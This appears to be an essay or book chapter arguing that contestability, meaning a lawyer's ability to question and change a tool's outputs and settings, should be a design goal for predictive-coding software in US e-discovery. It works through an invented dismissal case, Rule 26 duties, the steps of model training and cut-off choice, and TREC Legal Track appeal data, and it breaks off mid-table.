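# Contestability as a design goal for lawyers' AI tools

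## Relevance, proportionality and the meaning of contestability

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. When those documents are scattered among hundreds of thousands of emails, lawyers use software to help find them. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Judge Peck (2012) accepted computer-assisted review "for use in appropriate cases". Such software relies on legal judgements about which documents matter and how much searching is enough, and somebody may have made those judgements before the lawyer opens the program. Contestability as a design goal means that the people who use these tools should be able to question, challenge and change the outputs and the choices behind them.

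In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer sues the company that dismissed him. He claims that he lost his job because he reported a fault in a brake, and his lawyers ask for every document concerning the decision to dismiss him. The company has 400,000 emails. Its lawyer runs them through a program that scores each one between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to fall within the request, and the 9,000 emails that score above 0.5 go into a folder for the other side. One email left out, with a score of 0.38, is from a production manager to the head of personnel: "Before we do the spring list, can we talk about our friend with the brakes?" The lawyer must now put her name to the selection. How much can she see of how the program scored the emails, what can she question, and what can she change?

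### What the lawyer signs for

Lawyers call this stage of a lawsuit discovery, or e-discovery when the files are electronic. Its purpose, according to *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, is to get at the facts and reduce surprise at trial without the cost and delay of involving a judge. The company, called the producing party, searches its own files, and the engineer, called the requesting party, sees only what the company hands over.

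The current Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the limits of the search. A party may obtain "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense" if it is also proportional to the needs of the case (University of Iowa, *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*).

A document is relevant if it bears on a claim or defence, and reviewers call it "responsive" if it answers a request. The brake email is plainly relevant once a reader knows who the friend is. Emails about other engineers who reported faults and kept their jobs are harder to judge. *Rule 26*, from the e-discovery organisation EDRM, reprints a note by the committee that drafts the rules. The note gives "other incidents of the same type" as an example of information that can be relevant if the request is suitably focused, but someone still has to decide which incidents are of the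 same type.

Proportionality is the test of whether further discovery is worth its cost. The rule lists six considerations without assigning them weights: the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. The committee warned in 2015 that money is only one factor, and that a case about employment practices or free speech may matter far beyond the sum involved. It also observed that each side usually has only part of the information needed to apply the test. The company knows what another month of searching would cost, and the engineer's lawyers know why they want the emails. The committee expected the two sides to reduce these uncertainties by talking early on, and the court to settle what remained.

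A software maker who chooses a default cut-off before the lawsuit exists knows neither of these things. That default is an embedded choice, meaning a judgement contained in a tool's data, settings or defaults, whether or not anyone made it knowingly.

The company must also judge which documents are privileged. It may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but it must say that it is doing so and describe them well enough for the engineer's side to assess the claim of privilege. Since December 1, 2025, the parties have also had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will meet this requirement, as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) explains.

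Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer of record to sign every discovery response. By signing, she certifies, after "a reasonable inquiry", that the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. For a production, this means she has made "a reasonable effort to assure" that the client has provided everything responsive that is available to him, in the committee's words, which the court quoted in Justia's *McFadden et al v. Meeker Housing Authority et al*. The standard is objective, and the court decides what was reasonable in all the circumstances. She does not certify that the production is complete. Some plaintiffs' lawyers have tried to apply the rule's phrase "complete and correct" to all discovery, but Drug & Device Law (2019), a practitioners' blog, points out that it covers only the initial disclosures that each side makes unprompted.

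A lawyer is not in breach merely because an email is missing, but may be if nobody looked for it. In *Grullon v. Lewis* (June 2025), a New York federal court held it inappropriate to assume that a client's own collection of documents is complete without taking steps to find significant gaps (reported in EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight*). A California federal court had been slightly less strict about method in *Optronic v. Ningbo Sunny* (2020). According to the law firm K&L Gates, the ruling does not require counsel to run or directly supervise the review, but giving guidance without ever checking whether anyone followed it is not enough, and the lawyers' lack of involvement in that case warranted sanctions. Calling a search "diligent" is also not enough. The court in the *Mia Aesthetics* case complained that the word allowed no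 real evaluation of the search, as EDRM's *"Diligent Search," But No Responsive Data Is Insufficient Response* reports.

Those disputes were about clients and lawyers who searched badly, not ranking software. But if a lawyer is not allowed to assume that her client found everything, it is hard to see why she could assume that a program did.

### Four properties of a tool

People who want better software for this job ask for it to be transparent, explainable, configurable or contestable, often using the words as if they meant the same thing. We can use the brake email to distinguish them by imagining that the company's lawyer has a different program each time.

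Transparency is access to information about a system's existence, data, rules, settings or outputs. *Shaping Our Tools*, a chapter by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan on machine learning in the professions, describes several versions of it in American federal law. Privacy statutes make agencies announce that a record-keeping system exists and what it covers. Freedom-of-information law lets people ask how a system decides. Credit law entitles a rejected applicant to the main reasons for the refusal. Computer scientists tend to use the term for openness about a model's internals or outputs, whereas social scientists and statisticians also want to know how people gathered and cleaned the data and chose the thresholds. The lawyer needs the broader kind, because the 0.5 cut-off is a threshold. Suppose her program comes with full documentation of the model, its training documents, the cut-off and every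 score. She can look up the brake email and see that it scored 0.38, below the cut-off. But this information does not give her a reason she can follow, and she cannot change anything.

Explainability is a system's capacity to give its users understandable reasons for its outputs. Kluttz and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's review of more than 200 social-science articles, which found that people's explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. A good explanation picks out a few factors and shows somebody why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose the lawyer's program does this well. She clicks on the brake email and reads that it scored low because "spring list" usually appears in emails about stock, and because the email contains neither the engineer's name nor any word for dismissal. The vendor treats the training data and the cut-off as trade secrets, and the screen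 has no controls. She now knows that the program got the email wrong and why, but she can't change the result, so the email remains excluded.

Configurability is the user's power to set or change how a tool works, for example its criteria, thresholds or stopping point. A program whose only control is a slider for the cut-off is configurable. The lawyer, feeling uneasy, drags the slider from 0.5 to 0.35, and the folder grows from 9,000 emails to 31,000, which include the brake email. She has changed the result without having a particular error in mind. She cannot tell what the extra 22,000 emails have in common, and she cannot object to how the program assessed any one of them.

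Contestability is the property that lets users question, challenge and change a tool's outputs and the choices behind them. A program could be contestable even if its model were hidden, it gave no reasons and it had no settings. It would show the lawyer samples of the emails it had discarded and let her reject a verdict. It would then rescore similar emails, list those whose scores changed, and record her objection so that a colleague could dispute it. For example, if she objected to the verdict on the brake email, the program might bring up eleven more emails about "our friend". Corrections and settings can overlap, but a correction begins with a disagreement about a document.

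A tool this bare would be hard to contest well, though, because the lawyer could challenge only the errors she happened to come across. In practice, contestability depends partly on the other three properties. Kluttz and colleagues argue that explanation alone is not enough. They ask "at the very least" that professionals decide on matters such as thresholds in the context of use, and that these decisions stay visible to the system's users, which requires some configurability and some transparency.

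Their short definition of contestability is "the ability to challenge machine predictions". The longer one used here includes the choices behind the predictions, and interviews with people who build AI suggest why the addition matters. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), one interviewee described contestability as letting the user overrule a recommendation, as when clinicians send a patient for further review although the system had not flagged the patient as high risk. Another described a much harder kind of challenge. If a result depends on assumptions that somebody made while collecting and analysing the data, the user is unlikely to be able to run everything again with different ones. When the company's lawyer drags the brake email into the folder by hand, she is making the easy kind of challenge. It doesn't change the 0.5 or the program's association of lists with stock, and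 any similar emails she never saw stay where they were.

### An expert's challenge and an affected person's appeal

Much of the literature on contestable AI is about the people affected by a decision rather than the people using the tool. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) distinguish the two in *Designing for Contestation*. "Designing for contestability" lets expert users explore a machine-learning system and give it feedback, with the aim of better decisions. "Designing for contestation" gives the people affected by a decision the means to appeal against it, through enough information, a working procedure, or both. The appeal need not involve interacting with the system, and sometimes it shouldn't.

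Lyons and colleagues take their example of failed contestation from Houston, where the school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the system kept its source code and method secret. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated their right to due process, because they could not "meaningfully challenge" the terminations. The teachers needed reasons and somewhere to take their objections, which a better dashboard would not have provided. Lyons and colleagues therefore look for models in Australian administrative law, with its notices of decision, statements of reasons and layers of review.

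Later writers, confusingly, use "contestability" to mean the appeal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as giving a decision subject enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. By that definition, the company's lawyer contests nothing when she argues with her software, because the software has made no decision about her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are likewise concerned with people such as a rejected borrower or a student whom a system accuses of cheating. They distinguish people who contest a decision because they believe it was wrong from those who seek recourse, who accept the decision as correct and ask what to do differently to get another result next time.

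Their formal account shows where the lawyer's position differs. A system of the kind they describe decides "yes" when

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the information on record, $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of a probability, and $\tau$ is the threshold that the decision maker has chosen. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of $\tau$ as an ethical decision about which risks of error to accept. They then leave it alone and concentrate on challenges to $\tilde{x}$ and $\hat{p}$: the record is wrong, or it omits a decisive fact, or equally good models disagree about the person. For a borrower this is sensible, because holding a bank to its own standards is easier than persuading it to adopt new ones. In document review $\tau$ is the 0.5, and choosing it is partly a judgement about proportionality, for which the lawyer has to answer. A tool that let her dispute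 the score of every email and never the cut-off would be contestable only in part.

The engineer's lawyers are in a position closer to the teachers'. The 0.5 affects them, but they never see the program, and they can challenge it at the discovery conference or by a motion to the judge. Lawyers can be in either position. The public defenders in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) scrutinise AI in court for the people they represent, so they are advocates in an appeal rather than users correcting a tool. From here on, contestability means an expert user's challenge to the review software from inside the tool.

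### Why a profession has a special stake

Professionals differ from other users partly in asking software questions that call for professional judgement. Kluttz and colleagues compare two predictions about a hospital patient. Anyone can check the admission logs to see whether the patient came back within thirty days, but it takes a doctor to say whether the patient has pneumonia. Responsiveness also takes judgement, because no log records whether the brake email concerns the decision to dismiss. If a program's maker has fixed the answer in advance, the maker has made that judgement in the professional's place. Kluttz and colleagues worry about this "stealthy displacement of professional and organizational logics" by those of software developers. Delacroix, writing on computer systems and legal ethics, starts from the lawyer's duty to vulnerable clients and similarly argues that the presumption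 should favour systems that help lawyers live up to their specific responsibility, rather than wholesale automation.

On liability, Kluttz and colleagues cite a 1981 American appeal court decision about an aviation chart that showed terrain and elevation on different scales. The trial court had found that the pilots who relied on the defective chart were not negligent. The appeal court disagreed and divided the fault, reasoning that a professional pilot should have read the words and figures as well as the picture.

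Rule 26(g) provides for no such division with a software company. If a certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both. In *Good Faith in Discovery*, a former judge who also served on the rules committee writes that lawyers and judges seem to have forgotten or overlooked the rule, although it dates from 1983, so the risk may feel remote to many lawyers. But if the brake email surfaces later and a judge asks what inquiry lay behind the production, the lawyer who signed will have to answer. Replying that the program scored the email 0.38 would explain very little about what she did to check.

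## How predictive coding turns legal judgements into settings

The process that gave the brake email its score of 0.38 began weeks earlier, when somebody decided whose mailboxes to copy. Predictive coding is a kind of technology-assisted review (TAR). Lawyers mark a small share of the documents as relevant or not, and a machine-learning model predicts how they would have marked the rest. In the oldest version, as the practitioners' blog e-Discovery Team describes it, an expert on the subject of the case trained the software by reading a random selection of documents, and this training finished before the main review began. Practitioners now call this "TAR 1.0", to distinguish it from workflows in which the model keeps learning while the lawyers read.

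A lawyer who reads documents one at a time makes judgements as she goes and can revise them at any point. In a train-then-classify review, the software stores most of those judgements as a list, a set of marks, a weight or a number. Different people make them at different steps, and the lawyer who signs for the production sees only some of them.

### Collecting the files and turning them into numbers

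The company's lawyer, usually with help from the client's IT staff, chooses the custodians, the employees whose mailboxes and folders the company will copy. She then filters their emails and files by date, file type or search term. In the dismissal case, she might take six managers' mailboxes for the year before the engineer left and keep only the emails that contain his surname or a word such as "dismiss" or "terminate". The brake email contains none of these, so that rule would remove it before the program scored anything.

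Grossman and Cormack (2018) point out in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that culling limits how many of the relevant documents any later review can find. The number of relevant documents it excludes is hard to estimate, and teams too often leave the excluded files out of their quality checks. Grossman and Cormack developed and advocate a rival to the train-then-classify method, but this criticism of culling applies equally to their own method.

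The responsible lawyer normally makes or approves this choice, but she is less likely to see its effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Blair and Maron published in 1985. Experienced practitioners who knew a real collection well believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, when the true figure was about 20%.

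The program then converts each surviving document into a row of numbers. *Peeking inside the Black Box* (Brown, 2016) lists the steps: recognising the characters on scanned pages, splitting the text into words, reducing the words to their stems, discarding "stop words" that are too common to tell documents apart, and deciding whether to count single words or longer sequences. The software's developers have usually made most of these choices before the lawsuit begins.

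These seemingly technical choices can change what is left of an email. An ordinary list of stop words removes "before", "we", "do", "the", "can", "about", "our" and "with" from the brake email, leaving roughly "spring list talk friend brake". Anyone who has worked in an office would notice the tone of "our friend", but the model receives "friend", just as it would from an email about a friend's wedding. The lawyer in the dismissal case will probably never see the list of stop words. Brown argues that many such "technical" issues involve significant legal judgement, and that lawyers' reliance on non-lawyers for them has become a significant problem.

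### Choosing and marking the training documents

The model needs a "seed set" of examples to learn from. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, describe the usual seed set as a random sample, to which the team can add documents it already knows to be responsive.

Random sampling finds relevant examples slowly when they are rare. If one document in $N$ is relevant, a reader will go through $N$ documents on average to find one and $kN$ to find $k$, as Grossman and Cormack explain. At one in a hundred, fifty relevant examples take about 5,000 documents. They recommend running a search and marking the results, which is much quicker. But if training soon stops, the examples will resemble whatever the lawyer thought to search for. If she types the engineer's name and "dismissal", she will get personnel memos and formal letters, and the training set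 will have no example of a manager alluding to the dismissal evasively.

In other versions the program picks the training documents itself, typically those whose classification is least certain, so the developer's selection rule replaces the lawyer's search. Grossman told the ABA Journal, in *Courts and judges embrace predictive coding, but is it really fixing discovery?* (2015), that no standard process or checklist existed for any of this. A lawyer, a consultant or the program may therefore choose the documents, depending on the product and the team. The lawyer can look at the documents in the training set, but nothing shows her which kinds are missing.

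One or more lawyers who know the case then read the training documents and mark each as relevant or not. This is the most obviously legal step, and the responsible lawyer either does it or knows who did. But each mark records the lawyer's conclusion without the reasons for it.

The request for documents leaves it unclear whether emails about other engineers who reported faults and kept their jobs count as relevant. Suppose that twelve of these emails are in the training set. The lawyer thinks they have only a remote bearing on the case, and she has four hundred more documents to read that afternoon. She marks ten as irrelevant and two as relevant. The software will fit the model to those marks, and emails of this kind will tend to score low across all 400,000 documents. Her twelve quick decisions have become part of the working definition of relevance for the whole case, though she never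 wrote them down as a rule. A colleague who joins the team next month could read the request, the complaint and the review instructions without finding that definition.

A yes-or-no mark also doesn't record how much a document matters. An email that could decide the trial and one that barely answers the request count equally as positive examples, unless the team records importance separately and the software uses it.

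The team also needs to test the model. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, experts mark a separate random sample, the control set, and the team withholds those marks from the training. It compares the model's predictions with the experts' marks, adds more training documents if the match is poor, and repeats this until the accuracy is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what "acceptable" means. If the lawyer who undervalued the emails about other engineers also marked the control set, a model that reproduces her mistake will pass the test.

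### Fitting the model and scoring the rest

Fitting means finding weights that make the model's predictions agree with the marks. Logistic regression, one of the methods that Brown surveys, is simple enough to write out:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the document, $w_j$ is the weight of that word, $b$ is a baseline and $s$ is the score, between 0 and 1. Words common in the relevant examples tend to get positive weights, and words common in the irrelevant examples negative ones.

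With invented weights, the brake email might be scored as follows. From a baseline of −1.2, "brake" adds 2.1, "talk" adds 0.1, "friend" adds nothing, "spring" subtracts 0.6 and "list" subtracts 0.9. The total is −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. If the manager had left out "list", the total would have been 0.4 and the score 0.60, and the email would have gone into the folder for the other side. The weight on "list" is negative because the lawyer correctly marked many training emails about stock lists as irrelevant, not because anyone decided that lists of people were unimportant.

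Logistic regression is only one option. The ABA Journal counted at least 30 types of machine-learning classification tool, suited to different kinds of data, so the quality of the results depends partly on which type the vendor has built in. The lawyer may know little about this choice beyond the product's name. The article also advises lawyers to find out whether the tool can handle spreadsheets, numbers or audio. A model that classifies documents by their words cannot classify a voicemail without a transcript.

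Someone must also decide when to stop training the model. Grossman and Cormack describe two linked decisions, when the model has stabilised and how sensitive to make it. Together these trade the effort of training against the effort of later reading and the completeness of the result. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the workflow needs a review manager with substantial training in the software. That person probably makes many of these decisions. The responsible lawyer may see them as a line in a status report marking training as complete.

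The scores are fixed when training ends. The email's score of 0.38 is a prediction of how the people who marked the training documents would have marked it. It does not measure how much the email matters to the case.

### Where to stop reading

The reviewers start with the highest-scoring documents and work down to a cut-off. Two measures describe what they get for their effort:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents selected}}{\text{all relevant documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents selected}}{\text{all documents selected}}$$

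Recall falls when the selection misses relevant documents, and precision falls when it includes irrelevant ones. Lowering the cut-off raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

A lot of money depends on the cut-off. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a RAND survey in which review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. They also cite *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, where handling 322,524 documents from end to end cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

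A hypothetical case, larger than the engineer's, has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. Reading one document costs $1.50, and the readers make no mistakes.

| Documents read, from the top | Relevant documents found | Recall | Precision | Total cost | Cost of each further relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7,500 | 75% | 37.5% | $30,000 | $4 |
| 60,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 15% | $90,000 | $40 |
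| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 1% | $1,500,000 | $1,410 |

Reviewing the first 20,000 documents costs $4 for each relevant document found. Reviewing the next 40,000 costs another $60,000 and finds 1,500 more relevant documents, at $40 each. Reviewing all the rest would cost $1,410 for each of the last thousand relevant documents. Few judges would order that, but stopping at either 20,000 or 60,000 is defensible, and the table alone can't settle which is better.

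We can write the decision as a rule. If a document costs $c$ to read and a share $m$ of the next batch is relevant, each further relevant document costs $c/m$, which for the second batch is 1.50/0.0375, or $40. The team should continue as long as

$$\frac{c}{m} < v$$

where $v$ is what one more relevant document is worth to the case. The team can look up $c$ and estimate $m$ by sampling. But $v$ depends on the proportionality test in Rule 26(b)(1). If the plaintiff wants $80,000 in unpaid commission, spending $60,000 to go from 75% to 90% looks excessive. If the case is about a brake that failed and killed four people, it looks cheap. The scores, the costs and the recall curve could be identical in both cases.

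$v$ also varies between documents. The 1,500 could be copies of a monthly circular, or one of them could be the brake email. A relevant document scores low when it looks unlike the relevant training examples. Some of these documents will be trivial, but a reviewer would also expect to find among them the kind of evidence that nobody thought to look for.

Practitioners do use formulas that seem to avoid the judgement. One is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

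$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 0.50 at 20,000 documents and about 0.26 at 60,000, so a team that went by F1 would prefer the smaller review. It would do so in both the commission case and the case of the four deaths, because F1 weights recall and precision equally regardless of the dispute.

Another shortcut is to stop at a fixed recall, often 75% or 80%. Ahmadia and colleagues call this a common misconception and say the target should be proportional to the needs of the case. They suggest that a high-stakes patent case may warrant a different target from a routine employment dispute, though this comparison also needs care, given the rules committee's warning about employment cases.

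The table also includes a figure that no real team knows in advance, the 10,000 relevant documents, so a team has to estimate recall from a sample. To get within five percentage points at a 95% confidence level, it needs about 385 *relevant* documents in the sample, as Ahmadia and colleagues stress. With one document in a hundred relevant, that means reading about 38,500 at random, for $57,750. The team would spend nearly as much on measuring its recall this precisely as on raising it from 75% to 90%. A random sample of 1,500 would be affordable but would contain only about fifteen relevant documents. If eleven of those had scored above the cut-off, the estimate would be 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 92%, which includes both options in the table, 75% and 90%.

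The percentage also depends on which documents the team counts. Suppose the initial culling removed 3,000 of the 13,000 relevant documents in the original collection. The 7,500 found are then 58% of the relevant documents. The team could still report 75% if it counted only the 10,000 that reached the software, which Grossman and Cormack say happens all too often.

The vendor might set the cut-off through a default such as 0.5, or a review manager might propose a stopping point after watching the yield fall. The two sides might also negotiate it, and sometimes a judge has to settle it. The responsible lawyer can usually see the number, but to judge it she also needs the other rows of the table, which the setting alone doesn't show.

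### Reading for privilege

Lawyers generally read the documents above the cut-off before handing them over, removing the irrelevant ones and withholding the privileged ones. A model trained on relevance doesn't help them identify privileged documents, and can make the job riskier. For example, a memo from the company's own counsel about whether to dismiss the engineer would probably score among the highest in the collection.

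A common precaution is to flag every document that contains the name or email domain of one of the company's lawyers. The responsible lawyer or her team normally draws up this list, which is another embedded choice. She can therefore check it, but it will miss an outside adviser nobody remembered and a manager who pasted counsel's advice into his own email. She also decides whether people read every document or only the flagged ones. This step probably looks the most familiar to her because it most resembles the work lawyers did before the software existed.

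It also makes the review look more closely supervised than it is. Readers open and reject irrelevant documents that the program scored too high, but they don't see relevant documents it scored too low unless the team deliberately samples the discarded ones. In the larger case, readers who review the 60,000 highest-scoring documents will reject 51,000 as irrelevant, but none of those judgements bears on the 1,000 relevant documents they never see.

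### When the theory of the case changes

Lawyers often learn what a case is about by working on it. Suppose that four months into the engineer's lawsuit, a former manager testifies that the company drew up a list every spring of employees it wanted to get rid of. The engineer's lawyers now argue that he was one of several people on that list, and the court allows the new claim. Emails about a "spring list" are now among the most important in the collection, but the model still has a negative weight on both words.

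In the train-then-classify workflow, the new theory has no effect on the scores until somebody reopens the training, and the statistics can become misleading. Suppose a similar change makes another 2,000 of the million documents relevant, and 200 of those are in the top 20,000. The review has now found 7,700 of 12,000 relevant documents, so recall has dropped to 64% overall and is only 10% for the new kind of document. But if the team has not re-marked the control set, the test will still give 75%, which is the recall under the old definition of relevance.

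Ahmadia and colleagues offer two remedies when a final check reveals a gap in the subjects covered. The team can reopen the training with all the documents reviewers have marked so far and look at whatever now scores above the cut-off, or it can lower the cut-off. After a change of theory, lowering the cut-off is a poor remedy on its own, because reviewers would be reading further down a list ranked by the old definition. Reopening the training is better, but most of the marks it uses are old. If nobody corrects them, the emails about lists that the lawyer rejected in the first month will still train the system to score similar emails low in the fifth month, under the new theory.

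A proper repair would therefore mean re-marking the affected training and control documents, refitting the model, rescoring the collection and choosing a new cut-off. The lawyers would also have to recheck the documents they had read and rejected. All this would cost money after the budget had been spent, and the person who approved the original marks would have to ask for it.

### Remus's warning and the case against manual review

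In 2014 the legal scholar Dana Remus objected to how supporters of predictive coding argued for it. By her account, they claimed that lawyers' discretion is unreliable and inconsistent while computers are mechanically objective, so replacing that discretion with computers should reduce the cost of discovery and also solve its deeper problems of excess, abuse and mistrust.

Remus argued that if lawyers ignored the drawbacks of these tools, they would unintentionally surrender control to computer scientists and vendors. This would weaken the profession's authority over its own work and its ability to serve clients and the courts. She did not dispute that the technology could help with collections too large to manage otherwise, but she concluded that the profession has an ethical obligation to examine the drawbacks as well as the benefits and to take a more active part in designing and using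 the tools. In a later work with Frank Levy, *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, she criticised the literature on automation for paying too little attention to whether computerised methods fit the profession's values.

The steps above support her point about objectivity. The software consistently applies the same weights to every document, but those weights come from people's marks and the developers' choices about words. Consistency can also make a mistake worse. A tired reviewer who misreads "our friend" misjudges one email, whereas a model with the wrong weight on "list" will lower the score of every email that contains the word.

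Bill Speros, an e-discovery consultant, told the ABA Journal that many lawyers were "blindly relying" on predictive coding and found it easier to believe vendors' claims than to investigate them. That was his impression, and nobody appears to have counted how many did. But the ethics rules were moving toward Remus's position. In 2012 the American Bar Association revised its model rules to say that competent lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and Brown reports that 25 states had adopted the updates by the end of 2015. A draft opinion from the California State Bar told lawyers to become familiar with e-discovery technology, work with someone who was, or decline the case. Brown was uneasy that the opinion seemed to let lawyers rely on a technical expert who was not a lawyer.

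The reply to Remus is that manual review was never the careful exercise of professional discretion that this comparison assumes. On a large case, the alternative to software may be forty temporary reviewers with a memo of instructions. Each has to decide whether emails about other engineers count, and competent reviewers applying the same criteria select noticeably different sets of documents. Supervisors recheck a portion, but Grossman and Cormack observe that the vast majority of documents are read only once, and that the first reviewer's decision determines what happens to them. They also reject the idea that recall and precision are burdens specific to TAR, since both can be used to measure any method of review. Ahmadia and colleagues add that teams rarely validate a purely manual review, and that the parties seldom questioned the process because everyone understood it.

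The forty reviewers also have a working definition of relevance and a stopping point, but each has their own definition, and nobody has written any of them down. If the theory of the case changes, the supervising lawyer has to brief everyone again and send them back to the documents instead of reopening the training.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks lawyers' discretion was working well before the software arrived, but a weaker one to Remus, who was asking who exercises that discretion. A reviewer puzzled by "our friend with the brakes" can ask a colleague, and well-run teams have a procedure for passing difficult documents to someone senior. The program gives the email a score of 0.38 and processes the next one. The forty reviewers, whatever their faults, also work under the direction of the lawyer who signs, while the people who compiled the stop words and set the default cut-off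 have never heard of her case.

Remus's warning seems least serious for the marking, which lawyers still do themselves. Here the software can improve on manual review by keeping the decisions together in one record. The lawyer could reread her twelve marks on the other engineers in a few minutes and change them, if the program lets her find them and then rescores the collection. The warning applies much more strongly to the preparation of the text, the choice of classifier and the default cut-off, because someone outside the profession may have made those decisions and the lawyer may not know that they were made.

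## How lawyers ruled on disputed relevance decisions in the TREC Legal Track

When the company's lawyer marked ten emails about other engineers as irrelevant, she may have made a mistake or read the request more narrowly than a colleague would, and her marks don't show which. The Legal Track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) produced unusually detailed evidence on this difference, because it let people appeal individual relevance decisions to a senior lawyer and published the results. TREC is a yearly event at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has research teams try their search methods on the same documents. The Legal Track ran from 2006 to 2011.

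### A litigator's idea

The TREC Legal Track grew out of a lawsuit against tobacco companies that obliged the US government to search its own files. Twenty-five archivists and lawyers spent six months reading about 200,000 White House emails found by keyword search, and had no time to sample the other 19.8 million. Jason Baron, then director of litigation at the US National Archives, took the problem to TREC. In *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) used 102 documents and interviews with seven of the track's coordinators to reconstruct what followed.

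They found that the computer scientists had to unlearn habits from web search, where a few good results are enough. A litigator needs nearly all the relevant documents, and her idea of relevance changes as the case develops. In 2008 the coordinators therefore created the role of "topic authority", a senior litigator who defined relevance for one request, answered the teams' questions and ruled on disputes. Delgado and colleagues argue that this role-play made the lawyers equals of the computer scientists, because they trained the technologists as well as judging their software.

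This favourable account draws largely on the track's own papers and the people who ran it. Delgado discloses that he used to work for an e-discovery firm and had a marginal part in its 2008 and 2009 entries. But he and his co-authors acknowledge that the model took years of effort from many organisations, and that the track made little provision for the wider public, who might one day be plaintiffs or defendants.

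### Questions and appeals

The 2009 round used 569,034 email messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Counting attachments separately, there were 847,791 documents. Lawyers wrote a fictional complaint of securities fraud and seven requests for documents, on subjects from commodity deals to fantasy football. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes the topic authority, a lawyer, as standing in for the attorney who must certify the client's response. The topic authority could consider legal strategy and tactics when deciding what was relevant, and no opposing lawyer took part to object.

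Each of the eleven teams could spend up to ten hours per request asking the topic authority questions, and then had to classify every document in the collection as relevant or not. The organisers drew a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. First-pass reviewers marked these for relevance, using guidelines based largely on what the topic authority had told the teams. Professional review firms supplied the reviewers for three requests, and volunteers, mostly law students, handled the other four. The teams then saw the marks and could appeal against any they thought wrong, giving written grounds, to the topic authority, whose ruling was final.

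In 20 of the 24 submissions, teams used less than half the time they were allowed for questioning the topic authority. Delgado and colleagues report a consensus among participants that more time with the topic authority was better, but the scores don't establish this. The correlation between time spent and F1 was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.73. In reflections published by the TREC Legal Track, the seven topic authorities thought the quality of the questions mattered more than the amount of time. They preferred ruling on actual documents to categories in the abstract, and they complained that some teams never asked about grey areas.

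The teams won 3,469 of the 3,795 appeals they lodged, or 91%, a far higher rate than is usual for appeals. These totals are summed across submissions, so they count a document twice if two teams appealed against the same mark. Counting each document once, Grossman and Cormack (2012) report in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* that the topic authorities overturned 2,652 of 47,299 first-pass marks, or 5.6%. The authorities overturned 29% of the "relevant" marks but only 2.6% of the "not relevant" ones.

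The 91% may not hold for all conflicts, because the teams appealed only 18% of the marks that conflicted with their own classifications and presumably picked cases they expected to win. But two teams that appealed a much larger share also won most of their appeals. The search firm H5 appealed 234 of its 240 conflicts on the request about destroying documents and won 200. Equivio, a software company, appealed 932 of 1,373 on energy schedules and won 925. In these disputes, the first-pass reviewers were usually wrong by the topic authority's standard.

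The appeals also exposed a reviewer who had apparently misunderstood the assignment and looked for documents that answered any of the seven requests, instead of only the one about commodity deals. This reviewer marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the other batches. The organisers discarded the batch.

Appeals corrected thousands of relevance marks, but only where a team had the time and a reason to file them. Otherwise, the first-pass mark stood. On the request about financial analysts, one team filed no appeals and the other only a few, and Hedin and colleagues concluded that the scores for that request were unreliable. One improvement they wanted was to make the process "less dependent on participant initiative."

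The topic authorities could overrule any relevance decision that reached them, but they doubted that they could have described the teams' search methods accurately to an opponent or a court. Their definitions of relevance also changed during the exercise. The organisers had asked them not to volunteer to one team anything that had come up only in work with another, so some teams based their appeals on a cruder definition than the topic authority held by then.

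### Technology-assisted review against manual review

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, also used the first-pass marks to compare manual reviewers with software-assisted teams. They took five of the teams' submissions, one from H5 and four from the University of Waterloo, and estimated how the first-pass reviewers would have scored if they had read the entire collection. They scored both groups against the final marks, after appeals.

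| Request | Team | Team's recall | Manual recall | Team's precision | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity "prepay" deals | Waterloo | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
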